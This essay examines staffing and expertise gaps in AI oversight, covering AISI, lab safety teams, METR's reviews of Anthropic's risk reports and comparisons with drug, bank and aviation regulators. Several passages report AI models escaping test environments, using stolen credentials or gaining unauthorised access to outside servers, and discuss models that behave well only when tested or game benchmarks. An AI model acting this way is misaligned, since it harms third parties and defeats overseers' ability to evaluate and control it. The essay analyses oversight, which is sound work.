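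Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on early access. They suggest that it help British companies become trusted testers and do more research on how to verify developers' claims and trace the actions of AI agents. Such work would be harder for a foreign government to interrupt. But they warn against overstretching the technical staff, and more projects would leave AISI with fewer testers for each new model it can access.

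### Burnout and job moves

Two days before the news about access, the Financial Times reported that several AISI employees had taken leave because of psychological difficulties. A Korean news article, 이 (2026), *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), relays the report and describes anxiety and burnout among people who study AI's potential harms.

It may not be unusual for "several" of about 250 people to be on leave for such reasons, since any workforce of that size will have some people who are. The effect on AISI's work depends on who they are. Five absent technical staff would be about 5 percent of AISI's technical workforce, but they could be half of a ten-person team that tests for one danger. An annual headcount would not show either loss. The report also suggests that pay is not the only reason AISI might lose people, and a larger allowance would do little for someone who finds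 the subject distressing.

Hiring from AI companies can create political trouble even before the new hire has a chance to show favouritism. Collin Burns, the CAISI director whom the White House removed after four days, had been a researcher at Anthropic. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. If this deters other candidates from AI companies, CAISI will have fewer people to choose from, because the best-qualified candidates have mostly worked at one of a few companies.

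No study has yet tested whether former company staff at these institutes are more lenient toward their old employers. Toynbee and co-authors found such a bias among SEC staff who had come from accounting firms, and it faded after several years. AISI is only three years old, so any such bias has had little time to fade. AISI could check for it by comparing how many flaws its testers find in their former employers' models with how many they find in other companies' models. The sample would be small, but AISI has tested more than 30 models and knows where its staff used to work.

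Matt Clifford, who had advised the Prime Minister on AI, moved in the other direction in 2026, taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which invests public money in ambitious research. In a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked the government how it had assessed the conflict and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

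ARIA does not test models or regulate companies, so Clifford is not an overseer joining the industry he oversees. But much of the research ARIA funds involves AI, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to work with it on verification. Clifford could recuse himself from decisions that affect Anthropic, though that becomes harder as more of the agency's projects involve AI. A cooling-off period after leaving office, such as the one-year limit for senior US officials, would not apply to someone who holds both jobs at once.

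## Safety staff inside AI companies and outside evaluators

A developer's own safety staff normally see a model while the company is still training it, whereas a government institute can lose early access, as the UK's did for 17 days. The developer's safety staff may be the only people who can catch a danger before anyone starts using the model. Public counts of these staff are rough.

### How many people work on safety

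Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) suggested that everyone whose job is to make AI safe could fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson called the underlying count a rough estimate, and the comparison is also imprecise because long-haul airliners carry between about 200 and 500 people.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 40 full-time equivalents in technical safety research at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 in Meta's superintelligence group. These 90 made up about 15 percent of its worldwide total of roughly 600. METR, the non-profit evaluator, had 31, about twice as many as OpenAI.

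The analysis's figures are "an intuitive guess" based on each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published research. This method tends to miss people whose work stays inside the company, as much testing and release review does. One reader replied that Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author had revised the figures for past years upwards, and thought the true current total might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the estimate.

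The analysis lists 50 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, but the institute had about 90 in August 2025. If the analysis undercounted the four companies by the same proportion, they had about 160 technical safety staff between them, which is still few compared with the thousands of people who build their models.

The gap may also be widening. The analysis estimates that technical safety staff grew by 21 percent a year, and a reader compared this with growth of 30 to 40 percent among people who make models more capable. If safety staff grew by 21 percent a year and builders by 35 percent, the ratio of safety staff to builders would fall by about 10 percent a year, and by over 40 percent in five years. But the 21 percent is probably too low. The author assumed that each organisation had always been its present size, so Google DeepMind counts as having 30 safety researchers in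 2010, the year it began. This overstates the early totals and therefore understates growth.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, as companies must before they sell shares to the American public. The rules for these filings require a company to describe its workforce, including the number of employees, where this matters to investors, but not to disclose how many employees work on safety.

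### Who counts as safety staff

Even with perfect records, a company could report very different ratios depending on which jobs it counts as safety work. Suppose it has 3,000 employees, including 50 alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended. Another 100 people build and run defences against misuse, 30 test models for dangerous abilities, and 10 review the evidence before a release. The company could truthfully report 190 safety staff, or about one employee in 16. A critic who counted only alignment researchers would get one in 60, and one who counted only release reviewers would get one in 300.

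Counting part-time work can raise the total further. If 600 of the other employees spend a tenth of their time on safety, they add the equivalent of 60 people, and the ratio rises to one in 12. The field analysis acknowledged that the companies might have many such employees, whom its count would miss.

These jobs also involve different amounts of oversight. An alignment researcher who invents a better training method is helping to build the product, like a Boeing engineer who designs a safer control system. The testers and release reviewers are closer to Boeing's delegates, because they check what other people have built. Misuse teams do some of both. In the example, checking is the main job of only 40 people, so a company could double its alignment team without adding any overseers.

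Headcounts also leave out computing, so a company could invest heavily in oversight without hiring anyone. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing it needs during development. On a training budget of $1 billion, that would be $200 million, enough to pay 200 specialists $1 million each.

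### Time to look

Two testers who have a model for three working weeks will often learn more than ten testers who have it for three days, although both teams can do 30 person-days of work. The smaller team has time to follow up an odd result, run a two-week experiment, or wait for the developers to fix a flaw and then check the fix.

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models shows how haste can cause overseers to miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly and it had a live connection. In July Anthropic disclosed three of these cases after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It relied on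 an AI agent for the search because it wanted to publish quickly and the volume was large. The agent missed a set of transcripts, including one that contained the fourth case, from January.

Staff discovered the missing set in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Preparing for an outside review therefore helped expose an incident before the reviewers had read anything.

Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At one minute per transcript, a person working full time would need more than 80 years to read the flagged ones. No plausible increase in staff would have let people read everything. But a few more people with another week might have noticed that the July search had left out some transcripts.

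### Who can delay a release

A tester who finds a serious problem still has to persuade someone to act. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

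The written rules require a company to delay a dangerous model until its leaders decide the remaining risk is small enough, but those leaders also answer for the company's revenue. The safety group is in a similar position to the FDA office that could recommend a warning on Vioxx but not order one. Hiring more testers would give the group better evidence without giving it more power over the decision.

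The timing of review also matters because a model can do damage while only employees are using it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to released models, but only in some cases to models used internally, where the concern is that they might get around oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes additional checks. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. These steps let safety staff object earlier, when a delay would not yet disappoint customers.

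OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will accept a delay after an alarming event, but weaker evidence that a safety team could get one because of a worrying test result.

Anthropic has given itself more freedom to continue development. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the company dropped promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Chief executive Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility, and pointed to costly steps it had taken for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the share-offering documents as a warning to investors that Anthropic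 will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up AI development. Any employee who asks for a long delay has to argue against that plan.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Safety staff also need to be able to talk to outsiders who check the company's work. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

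OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

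The researchers disagree. Korbak wrote that the company's stated reason was the way he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

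Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policy allowed. Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and an employee could break a rule about them while trying to give an evaluator what it needs. In that case the rule would conflict with the job, and replacing the three researchers would not fix that.

By the 2025 count, three researchers would be a fifth of OpenAI's technical safety staff, though the real team is probably larger. The dismissals' effect on other staff could matter more. The three fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, have discouraged open disagreement about safety. If colleagues now tell evaluators less, the evaluators will know less about the product even if OpenAI fills all three posts. An anonymous staff survey like Boeing's could test whether staff have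 become less open, and would be most useful if OpenAI had asked the same questions before October.

### Three reviewers and a long risk report

METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees, according to Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a month-long pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 to assess the danger from AI agents the companies used internally. If all 35 employees had worked on the pilot, there would have been about nine for each company. Gyges doubts that more than a small fraction of METR's employees evaluate models.

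METR's October review of a 186-page report by Anthropic on the risks from its models is a good test of what so few people can do. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for cybersecurity specialists, Anthropic had raised its rating of the danger from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the reasoning behind that rating.

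The three reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made minor edits after hearing the company's comments but changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models probably can't do serious harm covertly and are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. It also argues that if they were misaligned in this way, safeguards such as monitoring would have some chance of preventing a catastrophe.

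Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

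It makes sense that the part about ability was the easiest to believe. A model that repeatedly fails at a long, covert task probably can't do it, unless it is failing on purpose. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, since a model may behave well only because it recognises the test, a limitation Anthropic's report acknowledges. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark.

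Reassurance based on a model's limited abilities does not last long when models improve quickly. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 1 percent chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, and a 50 percent chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.05 percent. If a later model has a 50 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk rises fifty-fold to 2.5 percent. Someone would therefore need to repeat the review for each much stronger model.

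Three people with one document therefore found weaknesses in the company's lengthy argument. They could not establish whether the models were misaligned or how well the safeguards would work under attack. They also depended on Anthropic to include the relevant evidence, just as FAA engineers depended on Boeing, whose documents gave them an incomplete account of MCAS.

### More access and more secrecy

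Five days before METR published that review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. The group is nearly as large as the smallest New York Fed teams at giant banks, although bank supervisors have legal powers.

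Two METR reviews of the risk that AI will automate AI research suggest that greater access to private material made METR's findings more useful. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. METR had seen some private material for that review, and by November it had seen much more. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This finding is more useful than the May one because it is about the models themselves rather than the quality of an argument. The models and the report had also changed between the reviews, so access may not explain the whole difference.

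The public saw less of the reasoning in a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. But it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points where other experts might have disagreed.

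Gyges thinks this trust is misplaced. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Anthropic could also end the arrangement at any time.

The last objection is the hardest to answer, and hiring would not address it. On independence, METR publicly disputed Anthropic's reasoning in May, October and November, which a captured reviewer would have had good reason not to do. This doesn't rule out a milder bias, like that of SEC reviewers towards their former accounting firms. A second team with no ties to Anthropic could check for such a bias by reviewing the same evidence.

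### What a staffing study would need

No study yet links an AI company's safety staffing to measured safety results. The counts above can't establish that link because they don't show what the staff found, what they missed or whether anyone listened to them.

Researchers would first need records of how many people tested each model, how many days they spent, what access and computing power they had, and whom they reported to. Companies would all have to use the same job definitions, or the one with the broadest definition of safety would seem to have the best-staffed team.

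Measuring results is harder. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Researchers could start with more concrete flaws, such as ways to make a model help with a cyberattack. Counting the flaws found would not show what share of them the testers caught, but comparing the findings of two independent teams can help estimate it. Suppose the company's team finds 40 flaws and an outside team finds 20, with 10 found by both. The company's team caught half of the flaws the outside team found, so if it caught half of all flaws, there are about 80. Both teams will tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap, so the true total is probably higher than 80 and the company's share lower than half.

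The study would also need natural experiments, because companies presumably assign more testers to the models that worry them. A resignation for family reasons, or a release date that moves because of a rival's launch, could provide one. Such cases would be rare. Five companies that each release four models a year produce 60 models in three years. If half of those went to well-staffed teams that missed a serious flaw in 10 percent of them, and half to poorly staffed teams that missed one in 20 percent, the result would be three misses against six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

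An experiment could produce results sooner. A company could plant known flaws in copies of a model, then randomly assign teams of three or ten people to examine a copy for one or four weeks, with or without its training records. This would show how much team size, time and access each help in finding flaws, at least those that resemble the planted ones. To learn what the company's leaders do when a team asks for a delay, which the experiment would not show, researchers would need a record of each recommendation that safety staff made before a release and the decision that followed.

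## Where the comparison with older regulators holds and where it breaks

Until someone runs a study like that, predictions about AI oversight have to rely on comparisons with the regulation of drugs, banks and aircraft. Leaders of the AI industry use the same comparisons when they propose rules. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US should regulate the most advanced models as the FAA regulates aircraft. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a different model in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers with the industry's money and under the SEC's supervision. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, wants an approval system like the FDA's, according to Shibu's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style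 Approval Process* (2026).

### What the proposals borrow

Under Amodei's plan, any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. A public agency could run the tests, or the government could authorise and inspect private evaluators to run them. The private version resembles the FAA's delegation to manufacturers, except that the evaluators would not be the developer's own employees.

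Hassabis would start with a voluntary system in which developers submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them to be sold in the US. Industry would provide most of the money, because the new body would need top technical staff and a lot of computing power. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea and that OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". In September OpenAI confirmed that work on such a body had begun, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies now hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. It would then lack an important feature of FINRA, which answers to the SEC.

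The most detailed case for copying the FDA is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023). Its researchers interviewed 20 experts and concluded that general-purpose AI models were at least as complex and novel as the riskiest medical devices. They recommended that developers should have to prove a model safe before selling it. A former FDA chief counsel told them that because companies carry the burden of proof, "there is interest in educating the FDA about the technology". If so, an approval requirement can narrow an expertise gap without any hiring. But companies have an interest in explaining only what helps their applications. Boeing, for example, needed the FAA's approval and presented MCAS to the agency as an addition to an existing system.

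The institute wanted any AI regulator to be funded at least as well as the regulators of other dangerous technologies. In 2023 Britain's aviation regulator had revenue of £140 million and over 1,000 staff, and its nuclear regulator had about £90 million and 700 staff. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets nearly three-quarters of the nuclear regulator's money but has little more than a third of its staff. The comparison is loose because AISI doesn't license anyone or inspect sites.

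### A handful of developers

The SEC examines about 15 percent of investment advisers in a year. Frontier AI developers are so few that an overseer with a hundred testers can look at every major model. In this respect, a low headcount does less harm in AI than in finance.

An AI overseer's workload is less even, though. If five developers each release four models a year and every review takes 30 days, the overseer will average between one and two models in review at a time. With random release dates, it would have four or more in review about one day in twelve. Such peaks would be more common if companies hurried to answer a rival's launch. An agency that oversees thousands of firms has a steadier workload, because one firm's busy month usually coincides with another's quiet one.

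Regulatory capture is also easier when there are few developers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the risk is greater where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. If five companies funded a standards body equally, any one of them could threaten to withdraw a fifth of its budget. A typical stockbroker has no such leverage over FINRA. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares the arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis after taking fees from the companies they rated.

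Concern about capture is more common than evidence of it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most did not think industry had captured US policy, but many worried about how much influence it had. They mainly feared weak rules or none, whereas Stigler's followers usually expect big companies to seek strict rules that keep out competitors. In 15 interviews, experts mentioned the industry's power to decide which problems policymakers discuss. Only one expert mentioned companies overwhelming officials with information, as Wagner described at the Environmental Protection Agency. That could change, because there were hardly any binding AI rules to comment on at the time.

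The interviews also suggest that the expertise gap already affects who wins arguments. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know far more than their opponents. The staffer also thought that technical staff made congressional offices less likely to propose the most extreme rules. Companies have helped pay for some of these staff. Their advice may have been good, but when the industry pays the adviser, it is hard to tell whether an office moderated its proposals because it was better informed or because the industry influenced it.

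*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that AI companies might capture a central regulator but argues that other groups might too. Lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies stand to lose from AI and could press for rules that protect their jobs. AI developers would then face organised opponents, unlike the companies in Wagner's account. But a lawyers' association that wants to keep AI out of the courts has little reason to check whether a model was thoroughly tested for its ability to help make biological weapons, so the developers could still be the only well-informed side on technical questions.

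### Access that a company can refuse

FDA and bank examiners have a legal right to see records. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that AI developers mostly decide for each release whether to give outsiders access, under a non-disclosure agreement. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* adds that companies have already broken some of their voluntary commitments.

An expertise gap does more harm when access is voluntary. An examiner who can demand any document can start with a vague suspicion and keep asking, but an overseer without that power has to know what to request and persuade the company to provide it. Headcount is also a poorer guide to what such an overseer can do. When AISI lost early access for 17 days, doubling its staff would not have got it any unreleased models.

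It is no longer clear how voluntary the US system is. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the government certain models up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created a system of prior approval in practice. It notes that the administration soon revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable and had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a few companies. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) quotes outgoing adviser Sriram Krishnan ruling out formal licensing. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials privately admit a completely hands-off approach won't work.

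The default rule determines whether a shortage of testers leads to longer waits or more missed dangers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, says the administration reportedly settled its framework in early August but did not publish it. Without the text, outsiders have trouble predicting which outcome to expect for the next model.

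### No settled test of safety

A drug reviewer can check whether patients in a trial had fewer heart attacks, but nobody has an equivalent check for a general-purpose AI model. The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose writers include former AI advisers at two US agencies, describes benchmarks that stop being useful because the best models score near the maximum, and results reported without their uncertainty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar problem in OpenAI's proposal for regulation, which depended on measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessment institutions, most of which did not yet exist.

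A staff shortage does more harm in AI oversight because overseers have to invent the tests as well as run them. If half of a 20-person team is designing next year's tests, only ten people are left to examine this year's models. Having to invent tests makes a lack of expertise even more harmful, because generalists can follow a good checklist but someone has to know enough to write it. If the checklist is bad, adding people to use it will produce more misleading results.

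Overseers who can't write tests alone may ask the developers for help. Hassabis expects the standards body to do this at first and to build its own secret tests later. Until then, a company that helped write the tests will know roughly what they contain. Secret government tests have a different weakness. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for which models need special handling and decides which ones meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake.

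In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist behind several of the FDA studies, thought that approval rules would fit frontier AI badly if applied without changes. Several companies may each help build and adapt a product, which makes it hard to say what the product is, and the harms are so uncertain that nobody can put reliable odds on them. But they also thought that better tests and experience with milder rules could remove some of these obstacles. Amodei says that Anthropic similarly supported only transparency laws until it judged that the risks had become clear enough to test for.

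The problem is smaller for some uses of AI than for others. The AI Now Institute (2024) thought the FDA's approach would work best for a specific application. A hospital, for example, can compare an AI system's readings of scans with what doctors later found. Testers of the general model beneath an application would have to list every possible harm in advance. For such models, AI Now suggested that financial regulators' approach to system-wide risk might be a better guide. Amodei's list of four dangers makes the testers' job manageable, but testers who follow it will not look for other dangers.

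### Models that last about a year

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that officials are too cautious because people blame them for approving a harmful drug but not for the deaths that occur while a good one awaits approval. Its example is beta blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients years after they reached Europeans. It contrasts the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a typical drug with AI models that "often come and go in just 10-15 months".

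That comparison exaggerates the delay from regulation, because the figure for drugs starts at their discovery and includes years of laboratory work and trials. The FDA's target for a standard review is ten months, which would still take up between two-thirds and all of such a model's life. A 30-day review would take up 7 to 10 percent, and that share would double if a shortage of testers added another month. A month's delay matters far less to a company that expects to sell a drug for a decade.

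Short product lives make understaffing more harmful whether or not models must wait for review before release. If they must wait, each week of delay costs developers more, and they will press harder for exceptions. If they don't have to wait, a late finding may concern a model the company has already replaced. A fixed 30-day limit on reviews could also lead to the kind of rushed decisions that Carpenter and others suspected at the FDA, where reviewers had about ten times as long.

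Passing a test also means less when the product keeps changing. The FAA faced this problem with Boeing's MCAS software, when it certified a later version than the one Boeing had assessed for safety. A developer can alter an AI model or the tools it uses at any time, so overseers may have to keep testing it after release, which leaves fewer staff to test the next model.

The effect on the revolving door is more mixed. When a bank supervisor who has worked through two crises retires, the agency loses knowledge that no recruit has. Knowledge of how to test last year's AI models goes out of date much faster, so a departure does less lasting harm. But this also means the overseer constantly needs people who have recently worked with the newest systems, and most of them are at the companies. In a policy brief, von Knebel warns that higher private pay makes such specialists hard to recruit, and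 that regulators who depend on companies for their knowledge risk "informational capture".

### Few failures to learn from

The FDA gained much of its power after disasters. From 1930 to 1937, Congress repeatedly failed to pass bills to expand that power. Then a medicine made with an untested, toxic solvent killed over 100 people, and in 1938 Congress required companies to submit new drugs for review before sale, as the Ada Lovelace Institute recounts. Bank supervision also has a long record, with enough failures and near-failures for Eisenbach and colleagues to estimate the effect of an extra hour of examination.

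AI overseers have no comparable evidence linking staffing to accidents. An agency cannot show a finance ministry how many accidents another 50 testers would prevent, and a government that cuts 50 will see no immediate rise in accidents. This lets a harmful shortage last longer, though it doesn't make the shortage more harmful at any given time. Bank supervisors can at least watch for risky lending, which tends to show up years before a failure. AI overseers don't yet know which early signs matter most.

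Reports of smaller incidents could fill part of this gap. Amodei would require developers to report safety incidents promptly, and the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted near misses included. Smaller incidents happen more often than disasters, but with only a few developers, even near misses will accumulate slowly. There is also less room to learn by trial and error if many services run on the same model, because a flaw in it could affect all of them at once, whereas a faulty batch of medicine harms the people who take it.

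### Labour that no headcount shows

The comparison so far has counted only people, which understates how much the leading AI companies can now build. Amodei writes that AI models could hardly program four years ago and now produce most of those companies' code.

It's hard to say how much AI widens the staffing gap. Suppose engineers used to spend 40 percent of their time writing code and AI now does all of it instantly. They can finish at most 1.67 times as much work, because the other 60 percent still takes as long. Checking the AI's code would reduce the gain, and AI help with planning and experiments would increase it. In this example, if AISI's own staff got no help from AI, its one technical employee for every 200 builders would be equivalent to one for every 333.

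AI can also widen staffing gaps at agencies that regulate other industries. Amodei expects it to produce many more candidate drugs, and warns that without reform they will "simply jam or overload" the approval system. If applications doubled with the same number of FDA reviewers, reviewers would have half as much time for each application, or the queue would grow. Amodei's remedies include accepting computer simulations in place of some animal tests and letting trials recruit fewer patients. These changes would speed up development, but reviewers would have to judge unfamiliar kinds of evidence, so the FDA might need different experts as well as more of them.

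### Overseers with AI assistants

Overseers can use AI too. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an assistant called Elsa, which can summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels. The agency said it was already using the tool to speed up reviews of trial plans and to choose sites for inspection. The next month, employees told CNN that Elsa had produced made-up studies. Because its answers need checking, a tool like this saves less time than it seems to. If it cuts three hours from a task but checking its answer takes two, the reviewer gains one hour, and a busy reviewer may skip the check.

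Automated checking has gone further inside AI companies. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins by its models, which human readers alone could not have done. But people had to notice that the AI agent in the company's earlier search had missed a whole set of transcripts.

AI will narrow the gap only if it helps overseers more than builders. If 100 testers and 20,000 builders both triple their output, the ratio of testers' work to builders' work stays at 1 to 200. If testers triple their output but builders increase theirs fivefold, the ratio falls to about 1 to 333. AI might help overseers more because much of their work is reading, and a good assistant would make it harder to bury an agency in documents. But AI also makes those documents easier to write.

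The builders will usually have better AI assistants. They can use a new model for months before release, while most overseers have only the models already on sale. A government institute with early access can use the new model only for as long as the developer allows, and usually for testing rather than general work. The disadvantage grows when progress is fast, because a six-month-old model is then further behind.

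Computing power may come to matter more than staff numbers. A tester who can afford to run a thousand AI agents for a week can search for flaws that ten colleagues would never find by hand. The US Commerce Department's testing centre has an annual budget of $10 million, while OpenAI's extra safety monitoring would cost $200 million on a $1 billion computing budget. This is why Hassabis wants industry to pay for the standards body's computing, though that would make the body more dependent on the companies it checks.

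The assistants can create a similar dependence. An overseer who uses a company's model to examine that company's next model may miss flaws that the two models share. Two checkers who each miss 20 percent of flaws will together miss 4 percent if their errors are independent, but 20 percent if they miss the same flaws. The company might also have trained its model, by accident or on purpose, to rate the company's products favorably. And the company could change or withdraw the tool during an investigation.

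Using a competitor's model avoids some of these problems, although models trained on similar data with similar methods may still share blind spots. Nobody can take away an open-weight model, but even the best ones trail the leading closed models by some months on hacking tasks. An overseer that most needs independence would therefore have to accept a weaker assistant or pay people to do more of the checking.

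## Measures that can make up for a staffing gap

Governments that cannot hire enough skilled overseers can turn to five measures. The evidence is strongest for requiring private audits, as long as the audited firm doesn't choose or pay the auditor. It is next strongest for rewarding employees who report dangers, followed by charging the industry fees to fund more staff and paying specialists more. Mandatory testing of AI models before release ranks last because there are hardly any results to judge it by.

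### Private auditors in Gujarat

Private auditors ease a shortage of overseers, and because audit firms can pay market salaries, they may also narrow an expertise gap. But the company being audited usually chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, in a separate trial from the one that doubled inspections. The state's pollution regulator is responsible for about 20,000 plants. Since 1996, many of the most polluting plants have had to hire private auditors, who measure pollution in three seasons each year and report to the regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed qualified engineers and scientists, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the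 regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but the measurements for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. Duflo and colleagues had engineers from independent colleges repeat the measurements. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

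The trial covered 473 plants and changed the system for about half, chosen at random. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

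False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more honest at the plants in the reformed system, so better incentives, rather than better auditors, explain the change.

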